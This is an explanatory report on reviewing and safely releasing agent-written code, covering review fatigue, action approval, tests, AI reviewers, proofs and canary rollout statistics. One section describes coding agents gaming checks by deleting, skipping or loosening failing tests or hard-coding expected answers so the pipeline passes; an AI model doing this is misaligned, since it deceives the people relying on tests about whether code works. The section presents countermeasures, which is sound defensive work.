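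Agent-written code tends to look clean and professional, which makes reviewers less wary. A colleague who wrote a strange line can usually explain it, but when an agent wrote it there may be no human reason behind it, so the reviewer has to work out the intent from the code. If reviewers approve such code without understanding it, the team builds up what practitioners call comprehension debt, which is code that nobody on the team can explain, and the next change to that code is harder to review. Even attentive reviewers can add to the debt if they read only for design and intent, because nobody learns how the lines work.

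Some reviewers instead distrust agents' code, so they read it more closely and catch more, but take longer. The same tools can therefore have opposite effects on review in different teams. Agarwal and colleagues present their model as a set of claims to test. Their sources are opinions, and those who write about coding agents include many early adopters and companies with something to sell. The interviews by Newman and colleagues offer some independent support, since those developers also described fatigue and shallow or skipped reviews.

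### Reviewing code and approving an agent's actions

Some of what an agent does never appears in a pull request. During a task, it may ask for permission to run a command, install a package or read a file. The command could delete data, or the file could contain passwords, and the finished code would look the same. So besides reviewing the code, developers have to decide whether to allow each of these actions, which is called action approval.

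Developers who review code carefully do not always review an agent's actions carefully. In a survey by Wu and colleagues, 105 developers said they carefully reviewed most or all agent-written code. Of these, 61% often approved at least one of seven kinds of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers, a difference that could be due to chance. Respondents most often skipped close review for access to the internet and outside tools (36%) and least often for reading secrets and other sensitive files (21%).

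People who knew about the risks were no more careful. Of those who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. Heavy users may hear of more problems and face more requests, but the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how much people used agents. Developers of systems whose failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm were also less careful than others on six of the seven kinds of action.

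Developers who inspected diffs, the line-by-line display of changes, less often approved destructive commands and changes to production settings without careful checking. The researchers suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check, whereas a request for permission may not. Only 20% of respondents logged or audited what their agents did, so most would have few records to consult if an approved action later caused trouble.

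### Signs that review has become a formality

Engineers call it rubber-stamping when a reviewer approves a change without studying it. In the records, such an approval looks the same as a careful one. In *The End of Code Review*, Monperrus (2026), who wants to end mandatory human review for most changes, argues that people rubber-stamp agent-written code because it looks right, it passes its tests, and real scrutiny takes too much effort.

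*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who each reviewed at least ten agent-written pull requests in public GitHub projects in 2025, 11,429 reviews in all. Between the first and last tenth of a person's reviews, the approval rate rose from 28% to 42%, and the average number of comments on the code fell from 1.01 to 0.79. Approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell over the period, so reviewers were not becoming more lenient in general.

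The researchers think habit explains this better than justified trust, partly because comments fell most among the reviewers whose approvals rose most. But better code would also lead to more approvals and fewer comments, and the agents received updates that year. The study didn't measure code quality, so it can't rule out either explanation.

Agarwal and colleagues found that the share of merged agent-written pull requests with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% by early 2026, the same as for human-written ones. This is compatible with Yu and colleagues' findings, since more changes may get a review while each review becomes shallower. For 40% of the agent-written requests, the only human reviewer was the developer who had set the agent to work, while 21.5% of human-written requests were reviewed without an independent person. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026)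 report in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* that many human comments on agents' pull requests are instructions to the agent, so a long discussion may contain no independent assessment.

Bodkin and colleagues found that in leading open-source AI projects, the amount of code had grown while human review comments per line had fallen. They propose a more direct test, in which an independent auditor picks a piece of work and the people responsible explain it without help from AI. If they cannot, work on it stops until they can. The proposal is meant for AI companies, but any team could try a small version on one merged change a week.

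The table lists signs a team can look for in its own records. Most also have innocent explanations, so they are reasons to check a sample of reviews but poor grounds for blaming a reviewer.

| Sign | How to check | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Approvals come faster than anyone could read | Divide the lines changed by the time from opening to approval | The change renames something in many files |
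| A reviewer approves more and comments less over time | Plot both figures for each reviewer | The code has improved |
| A reviewer approves dozens of changes in a row | Have a second person re-review some of them | The changes were small and routine |
| Comments concern only names and formatting | Sort a month of comments by subject | Authors fixed the deeper problems earlier |
| The only reviewer is the person who instructed the agent | Compare the two names | Team rules allow it for low-risk changes |
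| Neither author nor reviewer can explain the change | Ask them, without the agent's help | They have forgotten the details of an old change |

Yu and colleagues recommend rotating reviewers, so that no one person handles most of the agents' work, and showing reviewers their approval rates next to the defects that surfaced later. Fagan used a similar comparison to judge inspections, dividing the errors an inspection found by all the errors the program had contained. If reviewers caught 30 errors in three months and another 10 turned up in testing or production, they caught 75% of the known errors. The true share is lower if others remain undiscovered, but a steady fall from one quarter to the next would be a good reason to examine how people are reviewing. Fagan insisted that managers never use such figures to appraise programmers.

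## Tests, static analysis and AI reviewers

Human reviewers miss serious faults and run short of time, so teams also have programs check each change. These checks run in the pipeline, usually the quickest first, and a failure sends the change back to its author. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues, 2026) describes how projects in the 2000s and 2010s began to require that code build and pass its tests before review. One study it cites found automated pipelines in more than 90% of the GitHub projects it examined. Each check detects only certain kinds of fault, so a change can pass them all and still be wrong.

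### From type checks to security scans

Suppose the online shop charges $5 for delivery, or nothing on orders over $50, and the code for splitting an order between two addresses is ready.

The type checker usually comes first. It examines the code without running it and checks that each value is of the expected kind, so it stops code that adds an address to a price. It can't detect when code adds the wrong price. Static analysis also examines the code without running it, but looks for patterns that often cause trouble, such as a file that the program opens and never closes. When Google added one such tool, FindBugs, to its review process, developers fixed more than 1,000 of the problems it flagged. But a static analyser can't check code against the shop's delivery rules, and it raises false alarms because it often can't determine whether a risky sequence of steps can ever happen.

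Code written by AI models needs these simple checks too. *Unreliable in Practice?* (2026) examined 86,726 errors that seven language models made in four programming languages, and found that even the larger commercial models often made simple mistakes. Every error it examined either stopped a program from being built or made it fail while running. The study left out programs that ran normally but gave a wrong answer, and finding those requires tests.

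A unit test runs one small piece of code on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. For example, a test might check that delivery is free on a 60-dollar order and costs five dollars on a 40-dollar one. Unit tests are fast, so a team can have thousands, but they cover only the cases that someone thought of. If the threshold for free delivery is 50 dollars and nobody tests an order of exactly that amount, the tests will miss a mistake there. Unit tests also tend to replace the database and outside services with stand-ins that always respond as expected.

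An integration test connects the real parts, or realistic copies of them, and runs a whole purchase through them. It can reveal that checkout sends two addresses but the warehouse system uses only the first. Integration tests are slower, and they still use test data and light traffic. They can also miss a gradual decline in which no single result is clearly wrong. According to paddo, Anthropic's evaluations found no regression in changes that, once released, led to weeks of complaints about Claude Code in 2026.

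The shop should also test its old and new versions together, because both run at once during a staged rollout. A customer may start an order on a machine with the new code and finish it on one with the old code, which can't handle a second address. Teams can easily forget this test because the pull request contains only the new version.

Security scans look for passwords left in the code, outside libraries with published vulnerabilities, and dangerous patterns such as inserting a customer's text directly into a database command. They are much worse at finding faults in how the code applies the shop's own rules. For example, customers might be able to see a stranger's order by changing a number in the web address, yet every line of code may look normal. A reviewer has to know who is allowed to see what to recognise the fault.

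### How flaky tests teach people to ignore failures

A flaky test sometimes passes and sometimes fails on the same code, often because it depends on timing or on a network. Suppose a pipeline has 200 such tests, and each fails on correct code once in 200 runs. The chance that all of them pass is 0.995^200, or about 37%, so nearly two-thirds of correct changes get at least one false failure.

Engineers soon learn to press "run again", even when the failure is real. If new code contains a race condition that makes a test fail one time in five, a second run will pass four times out of five, and the fault will then go live. Pipelines that automatically rerun failed tests have the same weakness.

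A better response is to remove the flaky test from the gate, keep recording its failures, and give a named person a short deadline for repairing it, because the team loses the test's protection in the meantime. That person should also consider whether the test is sound and the product has a timing fault.

### The Azure Front Door outage of October 2025

On 29 October 2025, Microsoft had a global outage in Azure Front Door, which receives internet traffic at more than 210 sites worldwide and passes it on to customers' applications. The outage began with two software versions working on the same settings. It lasted from 15:45 UTC until 00:05 the next day, according to Microsoft's preliminary report, cited in CRN's *Microsoft's Eight-Hour Azure Outage*. It affected Microsoft 365, Xbox Live and thousands of customers' websites, among other services, according to InfoQ (2025).

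Microsoft's engineers explain the cause in *Azure Front Door* (Tiwari, Srivastava and Chawla, 2025). The service has a control plane, which accepts customers' settings and translates them into an internal format, and a data plane, the servers that use the result to handle traffic. A protection system called ConfigShield sends each new configuration out in stages and stops if errors or delays rise. The outage unfolded in three steps:

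1. Two versions of the control plane processed a sequence of customer configuration changes. Microsoft called the configuration "valid and non-malicious", but the two versions together produced internal data that was incompatible with the servers.
2. The servers loaded this data and reported success, so every health check passed. ConfigShield let the data spread worldwide and saved it as the last known good configuration.
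3. Afterwards, the servers cleared out old configuration data in the background. This triggered a dormant bug in the code that tracks whether data is still in use, and the main process on each affected server crashed. Without that process, the server could not handle traffic.

Another defect made the servers discard their stored copies of customers' translated settings. The servers took about four and a half hours to rebuild hundreds of thousands of these copies, according to a later post, *Azure Front Door* (Tiwari, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026).

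The missing test would have created settings under one control-plane version, changed them under the other, loaded the result on a server and waited for the cleanup to finish. Without the wait, the test would probably have passed, just as the health checks did. Picking the right sequence by hand is also hard. With 20 kinds of change, there are 8,000 sequences of three, and 64,000 if either version may process each change.

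Microsoft therefore planned more tests across versions and added fuzz testing, in which a program generates many unusual inputs. It also made the servers finish all configuration processing before they report success. Each server now has a separate process, called Food Taster, which handles no customer traffic and loads every new configuration first. In a January 2026 drill, engineers deliberately sent out a faulty configuration. Food Taster crashed, the update stopped within about five seconds, and customers' traffic was unaffected.

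The extra safeguards have made updates slower. A customer's change used to reach every site in five to ten minutes. The time rose to about 45 minutes after the outage, then fell to about 20 by March 2026.

Microsoft had some warning. On 9 October, incompatible data from a different control-plane defect had crashed servers, mainly in Europe and Africa, after engineers bypassed ConfigShield during a manual cleanup. That incident showed that an ordinary customer change could produce data that crashed servers, although three weeks was little time to build new tests.

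### When one agent writes both the code and the tests

A test checks whether code does what it should, but it adds little if one agent writes both from the same misreading of the request. Suppose a shop's 50-dollar threshold for free delivery applies to the whole order, but the agent applies it to each parcel. A customer who splits a 60-dollar order into two equal parcels then pays for delivery twice. If the agent's test also expects two charges, it passes, and a human reviewer who sees the passing test may check the code less closely.

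Agents can also weaken tests until they pass. An agent told to make every test pass can repair the code, but it can also delete the failing test, skip it or change it to accept a wider range of answers. It can also write code that returns the expected answer only for the test's input. The pipeline reports a pass in every case. A blanket ban on editing tests would not work, because a new feature sometimes makes what an existing test expects wrong.

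The most direct countermeasure is to keep some tests where the agent isn't permitted to edit them, and have the pipeline run that copy. If the agent can't read them either, it can't tailor the code to their inputs. When one of these tests has to change, the agent proposes the edit separately and a person approves it. A person should also set the expected answers for the most important rules. In the shop's case, a one-line test that a 60-dollar order in two parcels has free delivery would expose the mistake.

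Mutation testing measures whether the tests would fail if the code were wrong. A tool makes one small change to the code, such as turning "over 50 dollars" into "50 dollars or more", and runs the tests again. If they all still pass, the tests have a gap. In this example, they don't check an order of exactly 50 dollars. If the tool makes 200 changes and the tests catch 150 of them, the score is 75%. Deleting or loosening tests tends to lower the score, so a sudden drop is a reason to check what the agent did. But mutation testing can't reveal a mistake that the code and tests share. If the code wrongly charges for delivery twice and the tests expect two charges, they could catch every change to the faulty rule and get a perfect score.

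Property-based testing is better at catching shared mistakes. A person states a rule that must hold for every input, such as that splitting an order never raises the delivery charge, and a tool generates hundreds of random orders to look for one that breaks it. A 60-dollar order in two parcels would break it, and so would many others. A person can check three such rules more easily than forty examples. An agent can draft the rules, but someone who knows the shop's policy has to confirm them, because the draft may contain the same misreading.

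### How accurate AI reviewers are

An AI reviewer receives the edited lines, often with the surrounding code and the team's instructions, and comments on the pull request. It can use the meaning of names and documentation, so it can find faults that match no fixed pattern. Researchers judge such a tool by precision, the share of its comments that are useful, and recall, the share of real problems it finds.

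The largest comparison, *CodeReviewBench* (Zhang, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026), collected public pull requests on GitHub and used a language model to judge whether developers acted on each AI comment. In the month to 20 April 2026, Cubic had the highest precision, at 75.5%. CodeRabbit had the highest recall, at 49.9% of the issues that developers went on to fix. These figures leave out more than half of the pull requests, because nobody responded after the AI review. Precision would be lower if a lack of response counted as rejection.

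The researchers also tested tools on 50 pull requests in which experts had identified 136 issues. The median commercial tool found 46.7% of them, and 44.5% of its comments matched an issue on the list. Three or more tools independently raised each of 41 concerns that were not on the list, so the list was incomplete and the tools' true precision was probably higher. In a separate check, experts judged that 60.7% of 150 AI comments identified real issues. Most of the researchers work for Martian, which runs the benchmark, and two work for companies whose tools it ranks.

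All the tools did worse on large changes, mainly because they missed more problems. A score that combines precision and recall was nearly 28 points lower for changes of at least 1,000 lines than for changes of up to 50. Authors should therefore keep changes small for AI reviewers as well as human ones.

Developers seem to accept many of the AI reviewers' comments. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) examined 54,713 AI comments in 341 public Python projects. People had marked 72.9% of GitHub Copilot's comments as resolved, 67.2% of Cursor's and 54.8% of OpenAI Codex's. However, an earlier study cited in the paper found that 60% to 70% of AI comments stayed unresolved, so the rate depends heavily on the tool, the project and the definition of "resolved". A developer can also mark a comment as resolved without changing any code.

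A higher rate also does not mean that a tool finds more bugs. Only 18% of Copilot's resolved comments were about functional defects, compared with about 88% for Cursor and Codex. Copilot commented more on documentation and alternative approaches, and developers may find these suggestions easier to accept.

Cynthia and colleagues also read 470 discussions of unresolved comments. In 112 of them, the developer explained that the code was deliberate, and in 67 the AI's suggestion was wrong. Another 114 comments had been useful, but nobody had marked them as resolved. Comments that included a ready-made edit were the most likely to be resolved.

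AI reviewers also leave gaps. In a survey by Newman and colleagues, 54% of developers found the AI's comments incomplete at least half the time, and many responded by giving the tool project-specific instructions. Kamalı and colleagues cite a study in which people who reviewed code with AI help found a larger number of minor issues but not of serious ones.

More elaborate instructions can make an AI reviewer's judgments worse. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) gave models correct and faulty programs and asked whether each met its requirements. The models sometimes found fault with correct code, and asking them to explain their verdict and propose a repair could make this error more common.

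False alarms do more damage when the reviewer can rewrite the code. Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, had one model write solutions to 116 programming puzzles and another review them and submit a final version, without running any code. Claude Opus 4.7 alone solved 91.4% of the puzzles. After Codex, running GPT-5.5, reviewed Claude's solutions, only 82.8% were correct, because Codex repaired 3 programs and broke 13. When Claude reviewed Codex's solutions, the share that were correct rose from 71.6% to 89.7%. Newer models may do better, and being able to run tests helps a reviewer. Still, a team should treat an AI reviewer's edit as a new change and rerun all the tests.

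### Why two reviewers can share a blind spot

A team whose AI reviewer misses 30% of faults might add a second that also misses 30%. Out of 1,000 faults, the first misses 300. If the two make their errors independently, the second misses 30% of those 300, so 90 faults (9%) get past both. But if the second has similar weaknesses and misses 80% of what the first missed, 240 faults (24%) get past both. Its overall miss rate is still 30%, because it misses only 60 of the 700 faults that the first caught.

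| Share of the first reviewer's misses that the second also misses | Faults that get past both, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 30% (independent errors) | 90 |
| 50% | 150 |
| 80% | 240 |
| 100% | 300 |

To find out which row of the table applies to it, a team has to give both reviewers the same set of known faults and count the ones that both miss. Measuring each reviewer separately doesn't give that count.

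*The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that a writer and reviewer from the same model family will make heavily overlapping errors because they share a design and training data. Without an outside specification, such a reviewer can check the code only against the code itself. Self-review can still help. In the experiment by Xiang and colleagues, Codex raised its results from 71.6% to 84.5% by reviewing its own programs.

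Some evidence suggests that mixing models helps. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of work by Claude Opus 4.6, a third of them code and the rest tutorials and presentation scripts. Two reviews by the same model found 42.7% of the errors between them, while one review by that model and one by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. But the mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come from using a more capable reviewer. Google's cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash did no better than Claude reviewing its own work. The experiment was small, and Song could not fully verify the records of the same-model reviews.

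Models from different companies don't make independent errors either. Song cites an analysis of more than 350 models. On one set of questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Similarly, all 20 tools that Zhang and colleagues tracked missed the same 6 of the 136 expert-listed issues. If each tool had independently missed 53% of the issues, roughly the median, the chance of all 20 missing even one issue in common would be about 1 in 2,000. Some issues are harder to find than others, and a few on the list may not be real problems, but a team that adds more reviewers of the same kind still can't count on the low miss rates that independence would give.

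Monperrus, who wants agents to take over most code review, accepts that the writing and reviewing agents may share blind spots. He proposes using several reviewers with different models and instructions, all of which must approve a change. This also increases false alarms. If two reviewers each wrongly object to 20% of sound changes, independently of each other, they hold up 36% in total. Checks that work differently, such as tests based on the specification or mathematical proofs, are more independent than additional AI reviewers.

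### Project C2 and mathematical proof

On 30 November 2026, AWS announced Project C2, which combines language models with automated reasoning, the use of mathematical logic to establish how a program can behave. Brooker (2026) reports in *Project C2* that the system found more than 800 bugs in 22 popular open-source projects. AWS also uses it on its own services, including DynamoDB, and has opened it to a limited number of customers.

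Lagonsin (2026), in *AWS launches Project C2 to spot rare software bugs*, describes how it works:

1. The system examines the code and its documentation and works out how the software is meant to behave.
2. It tries to prove that the code behaves that way in every possible case, with tools such as the proof checker Lean.
3. If the proof fails, either the code has a bug or the system has misunderstood the intention, in which case it revises its description.
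4. For a suspected bug, it writes a test that reproduces the fault in the real software. It can then develop and test a repair.

Proof is useful here because there are far too many cases to check by testing or by reading the code. When three machines use a standard procedure called Paxos to agree on one value, the steps of a single round can happen in more than 90,000 different orders, even if no messages are lost. Brooker also notes that subtle bugs tend to be in the code that handles failures, which rarely runs but matters most during an outage.

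One of the bugs was much like the DynamoDB race condition. In a database spread over several machines, one machine acts as leader and manages leases, which give a program temporary control of something. A machine that was no longer leader could keep processing expired leases using outdated information, after a new leader had reassigned them. A company that expected to run one payment program could end up running two and charge customers twice.

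The reproducing test in step 4 is a strong guard against false alarms because an engineer can run it and watch the software fail. However, AWS has a product to promote, and the total of 800 doesn't show how many reports were wrong or how many bugs were serious.

Proof can also show that no more bugs of a given kind remain, which testing can't do. AWS engineers used it to find a bug in the storage service S3 and to prove that no others of its type were left. Smith (2026) reports in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* that Anthropic and the company Theorem used Claude to prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries. Nobody could read 180 million lines of proofs, but a program can check them, so people have to read only the statements they prove.

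That statement can still be wrong, because Project C2 infers the intended behaviour partly from the code. If the shop's code and documentation both apply the free-delivery threshold to each parcel, the proof could succeed and customers would still pay twice. Someone who knows the shop's policy has to check the statement.

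## Choosing the steps and waiting times of a staged rollout

A staged rollout limits the harm from faults that get past review, tests and proofs. The team decides how many users to start with, how long to wait before adding more, and which results should stop the rollout. Smaller steps and longer waits reduce the harm, but they also delay good changes, including repairs.

### From the first canary to full release

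Suppose the online shop is ready to release its split-delivery code. A rollout could go as follows:

1. The team picks a canary that is small but resembles the rest of the customers. A random 1% is better than the head office staff, who may all use the same browser and never order from abroad.
2. It chooses what to measure, such as failed checkouts and response times, and writes down the results that will stop the rollout.
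3. It keeps everyone else on the old version as a control group and compares the two groups over the same hours.
4. It waits until the canary has handled enough requests, including some at the busiest time of day.
5. If the canary is doing no worse, the pipeline widens the rollout, perhaps to 5%, 20% and then everyone, with a new comparison each time.
6. If the canary breaches a limit, the pipeline stops the rollout and returns those customers to the old version without waiting for a person.

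For the second step, Google's *Canarying Releases* recommends ranking measurements by how well they reflect problems that users notice, and using perhaps a dozen at most. Failed requests and slow responses are good choices, but processor load is often a poor one because it can rise without affecting users. Changes to an AI agent need additional measurements. AWS's *AGENTOPS03-BP02 Implement CI/CD pipelines tailored to agentic system deployment (AgentOps)* suggests tracking how often the agent completes its task, picks the right tool and makes things up. It advises teams to set the first limits at the agent's current performance and tighten them as the agent improves.

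The team has to measure the canary separately. If the canary gets 5% of the traffic and a fifth of its requests fail, the failure rate of the whole service rises by only one percentage point, which may look like ordinary noise. The measurement also has to cover only the time since the canary began. For a 30-minute canary, an "errors in the past hour" figure would include errors that happened before it started.

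As in Meta's health checks, the control group accounts for changes in traffic over time, which a before-and-after comparison would not. With Kayenta, a canary analysis tool that Google and Netflix developed together, the canary can run beside a newly started copy of the old version, as *Google Taps Netflix for Open Source Canary Analysis* describes. Comparing two new copies is fairer because a program that has just started is often slower than one that has been running for weeks.

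Comparing the canary with a control group running at the same time can still miss problems, because the two groups usually share databases and networks. If the canary overloads a shared database, both groups slow down and the comparison may show little difference. Google therefore advises teams to set absolute limits as well, such as a maximum response time for the whole service.

### Canaries, blue-green deployment, regional waves and feature flags

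A canary is one of several ways to limit who gets a change. In blue-green deployment, a team runs two complete copies of production, installs the new version on the idle copy and switches traffic to it. In regional waves, the team updates one geographic region, then a few more, then the rest. Teams can also use feature flags to limit a change to chosen users.

| Method | Who meets a fault first | Main cost | How quickly the team can reverse it |
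|---|---|---|---|
| Canary | A small share of requests or machines | Separate measurements for each group, and waiting time | Fast, by sending the canary's traffic back to the old version |
| Blue-green | Everyone, unless the team splits the traffic | Twice the servers | Fast, by switching back to the other copy |
| Regional waves | Everyone in the first region | Days of waiting, with two versions live | Slower if the team has to reinstall the old version across a region |
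| Feature flag | Whichever users the team selects | Two paths through the code to test and later clean up | Usually seconds, by turning the flag off |

Blue-green deployment on its own moves all users at once, so a team can only compare the service before and after the switch. Moving traffic gradually avoids this by making the new copy a canary. A feature flag controls only the code that developers put behind it, so it can't undo an upgrade to a library that the whole program uses. Large services combine several methods, for example by starting each regional wave with a canary.

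### How long a canary has to run

Suppose a service handles one million requests an hour, and 0.1% of them normally fail. A canary with 1% of the traffic handles 10,000 requests an hour, of which about 10 fail. That number varies by chance, and if failures are independent, its standard deviation is about the square root of the average, √10, or 3.2.

If a change doubles the failure rate, the canary has about 20 failures in the first hour instead of 10. That is about three standard deviations above normal, which rarely happens by chance. If the change raises the failure rate by only 10%, it adds one failure an hour. After *t* hours there are *t* extra failures, and the standard deviation is √(10*t*). The extra failures reach three standard deviations when *t* = 3√(10*t*), which gives *t* = 90 hours, or almost four days.

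More generally, the wait in hours is 9/(*nr*²), where *n* is the canary's normal number of failures per hour and *r* is the relative rise in that number. To catch a rise half as large, a team must wait four times as long.

| Rise in the failure rate | Wait with a 1% canary | Wait with a 10% canary | Extra failures by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (doubled) | 54 minutes | 5 minutes | 9 |
| 50% | 3.6 hours | 22 minutes | 18 |
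| 20% | 22.5 hours | 2.3 hours | 45 |
| 10% | 90 hours | 9 hours | 90 |

The table assumes that the team knows the normal failure rate, which is nearly true when the control group is much larger than the canary. If the control is a fresh copy of the old version with no more traffic than the canary, its failure rate varies by chance just as much, and the waiting times double.

As the last column shows, a mild fault causes the same number of extra failures before it can be detected whether 1% of users run the new version for 90 hours or 10% run it for nine, so the larger canary saves time without adding failures. A severe fault, however, does more damage in a larger canary. If a change breaks every request and the pipeline takes five minutes to stop it, about 830 requests fail with a 1% canary and about 8,300 with a 10% canary. A team should therefore start with a small, short step to catch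 severe faults, then look for milder ones in a larger step with a longer wait.

A service with less traffic needs a larger canary. With 10,000 requests an hour instead of a million, a 1% canary would take 90 hours to reveal even a doubled failure rate. KL and colleagues describe how people who write a health check at Meta can have the pipeline skip it on the smallest canaries, because they produce too little data to support a conclusion.

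The waits in the table also give only about an even chance of detection, so detecting a problem reliably takes longer. If the failure rate doubles, the number of failures has about a 53% chance of passing the three-standard-deviation mark in the first hour (20 or more failures) and about an 85% chance after two hours.

Slow responses usually show up sooner than rare failures because every request provides a measurement. *ICAN-Deploy* (2026) uses a standard formula for the number of measurements needed in each group, *N* ≈ 2(*z*α + *z*β)²σ²/Δ², where σ is the standard deviation of the measurements and Δ is the smallest change worth catching. The two *z* values depend on how many false alarms and missed faults the team will accept. For a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detection, they are 1.645 and 0.842. If response times have a standard deviation of 100 milliseconds, detecting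 a rise of 10 milliseconds takes about 1,240 requests per group, which the canary in the example handles in under eight minutes.

### Checking often without raising false alarms

A pipeline has to check results repeatedly, because waiting 90 hours for the first check would let a severe fault run for days. Each check is another opportunity for a false alarm. Suppose the pipeline tests 12 measurements every hour for a day, or 288 tests. If each has a 0.135% probability of exceeding three standard deviations by chance, and the tests are independent, a sound change has a 32% probability of setting off at least one alarm.

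Netflix's engineers had this problem with Kayenta. Its statistical tests are valid only if a team runs them once, but developers kept running them early to see whether anything was wrong. Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian (2022), in *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing*, describe Netflix's solution, a sequential test. It requires stronger evidence so that the total chance of a false alarm stays below a chosen limit, even if the software checks after every new measurement. The test can stop a bad release as soon as the evidence is strong enough. A second rule ends the test once any remaining difference must be too small to matter, so developers know the longest they might have to wait.

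The Netflix test also compares the full range of results, because an average can hide harm. Suppose that, of 100 viewers, 50 wait a tenth of a second less for a film to start and one waits five seconds longer. The average is unchanged, but that one viewer may already have had a slow connection and may give up on the service. *Anytime-Valid Linear Models and Regression Adjusted Causal Inference in Randomized Experiments* (2022) uses data from a streaming canary to show that adjusting statistically for other known influences on the measurements can give an answer sooner.

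Kayenta turns its comparisons into a score. Spinnaker's *How canary judgment works* describes the default method, which flags a measurement only at 98% confidence that the difference is real. The score for a group of measurements is the percentage that pass. A high score lets the rollout continue, a low one triggers a rollback, and a team can send a marginal one to a person for approval. By default, if 19 of 20 equally weighted measurements pass, the score is 95, even if the one that failed is completed payments. Teams can prevent this by marking a measurement as critical, so that a large enough deterioration in it sets the whole score to zero.

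A pass also does not prove that the new version is as good as the old one. In one of Spinnaker's examples, response times rise by 23%, above the team's limit of 20%, and the canary still passes because the data vary too much to rule out chance. For an important measurement, a team should treat such a result as a reason to wait longer.

Meta reduced false alarms by improving the checks. Engineers can replay a proposed check against 30 days of past data, including known incidents, to see which faults it would have caught and how often it would have stopped a good release. KL and colleagues report that the false-positive rate across Meta fell from 12.1% to 2.7% in a year. Most teams never changed the standard checks that came with a new service, so improving these defaults helped more overall than assisting teams with custom checks.

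### Amazon's schedule

AWS (2021) published a detailed rollout schedule in a submission to the US standards agency NIST, taken from a 2020 article by the AWS engineer Clare Liguori. When the article was written, AWS had 24 regions, each with several availability zones, which are separate groups of data centres. The schedule is mainly meant to keep a bad change from affecting several regions, or several zones in one region, at the same time.

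Every wave starts with a "one-box" stage, in which a single machine or its equivalent runs the new code and serves at most 10% of the requests in its region or zone. The pipeline then waits at least an hour. The first wave covers one region with little traffic, one zone at a time, and is followed by a wait of at least 12 hours. The second covers a busy region, where customers are likely to use all the new code. In Liguori's example, the next waves cover three regions, then up to 12, then the rest, with a wait of at least two to four hours after each. Most changes roll out with nobody watching, and a typical one takes four or five business days to reach every region.

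The waits get shorter because each wave adds to the evidence. In the example service above, 12 hours of data from a region with 4% of the traffic would be enough to detect a rise in failures of about 14%. An hour of data from one machine with a tenth of that region's requests would be enough to detect only a failure rate about two and a half times the normal one, so the one-box stage is there to stop changes that cause severe failures.

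The pipeline also waits for a minimum amount of use, for example 100 requests to a particular function. This guards against Knight Capital's mistake of staging code that had no real work to do. A hundred requests have a 95% chance of triggering a fault that affects 3% of requests, but less than a 10% chance of triggering one that affects 0.1%.

AWS automatically reverses a deployment if an alarm goes off for a problem such as too many errors, slow responses or an overloaded processor. The one-box stage has its own alarms, since one machine's errors may be too few to set off the alarms for the whole service. The pipeline also monitors the team's other services in case the change harms them. It doesn't start a new deployment while an alarm is active. Teams also avoid deploying at night, on weekends and often on Fridays, because an engineer would take longer to respond if the automatic rollback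 were not enough.

### Stripe's steps and its rollback rate

Stripe, which processes payments for other businesses, takes smaller steps. A1 Engineering's *Highlights from Stripe's annual 2023 letter* reports that a change goes first to a test environment with artificial traffic, then to one production machine, and then to 0.5%, 1%, 5% and 20% of real traffic, with pauses in between. The software compares each rollout against 55,000 measurements, and if it finds an anomaly, it takes the machines with the new code out of service.

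Checking 55,000 measurements requires a much stricter limit for each one. If Stripe flagged everything more than three standard deviations above normal, about 74 measurements would exceed the limit by chance at every check. The detection may also have gaps in the early steps. Stripe's job advertisement for a *Staff Software Engineer, Deployment Platform* lists extending detection "to earlier traffic-split stages" among the tasks.

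paddo reports that Stripe deployed its payments APIs, the interfaces through which other programs use its service, 5,978 times in a year and automatically rolled back 1,100 of those deployments. This is a second-hand figure, and paddo does not name the year. The summary of the 2023 letter contains neither number. It mentions about 400 deployments on a typical day to one core service, which would come to 146,000 a year, so the two counts probably cover different things.

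Even if the figures are exact, a rollback rate of 18% is weak evidence about safety. paddo notes that Stripe did not say how many of the rollbacks were false alarms. If all 1,100 were justified, the automatic checks prevented a lot of harm, but almost a fifth of deployments had passed the earlier tests with a fault. If half were false alarms, 550 good deployments were delayed needlessly. The rate also leaves out faulty deployments that the checks missed, so a team could cut it to zero just by loosening every limit.

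The rollback rate doesn't show how many customers a fault reached before the rollback, or whether several rollbacks came from repeated attempts at the same change. To judge the checks, a team needs to know what share of rollbacks were justified and what share of harmful changes the checks stopped. Meta estimates both by comparing each check's verdict with what happened next. For instance, if engineers deploy the same change again after a rollback and nothing goes wrong, the check probably raised a false alarm.

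### How Gandalf finds the change to blame

Microsoft's cloud business, Azure, made more than 300 deployments every day in 2018, and on a typical day about 45% of clusters (groups of machines) received more than one. When machines started to fail, engineers had to work out which change, if any, was responsible. *Gandalf* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) describes a program that does this and stops the rollout it identifies as the cause. Changes at Azure go through test, canary and pilot environments, then a lightly used region, a busier one, and finally the remaining regions in two halves.

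Gandalf works in five steps:

1. It forecasts how often each type of fault should occur, using the past 30 days, and flags any type that exceeds the forecast by more than four standard deviations.
2. On each affected machine, the fault counts as a vote against every component updated before it, and as a veto in favour of every component updated after it. A fault that was already common before an update probably has another cause.
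3. Gandalf gives the most weight to faults in the first hour after an update, and progressively less to later ones.
4. It checks where the faults happened. If fewer than 80% of the machines with the fault had received the update, it drops the accusation.
5. It estimates the impact from the number of machines, clusters and customers affected, and stops the rollout if the impact is large enough.

Gandalf's fast analysis covers the hour before and after each update and takes about five minutes. Its slower analysis takes about three hours but covers 30 days, which helps detect delayed faults. One network update caused machines to crash 24 to 72 hours later because its installation script had missed one hardware model. Gandalf correctly identified that update as the cause, although many others were under way.

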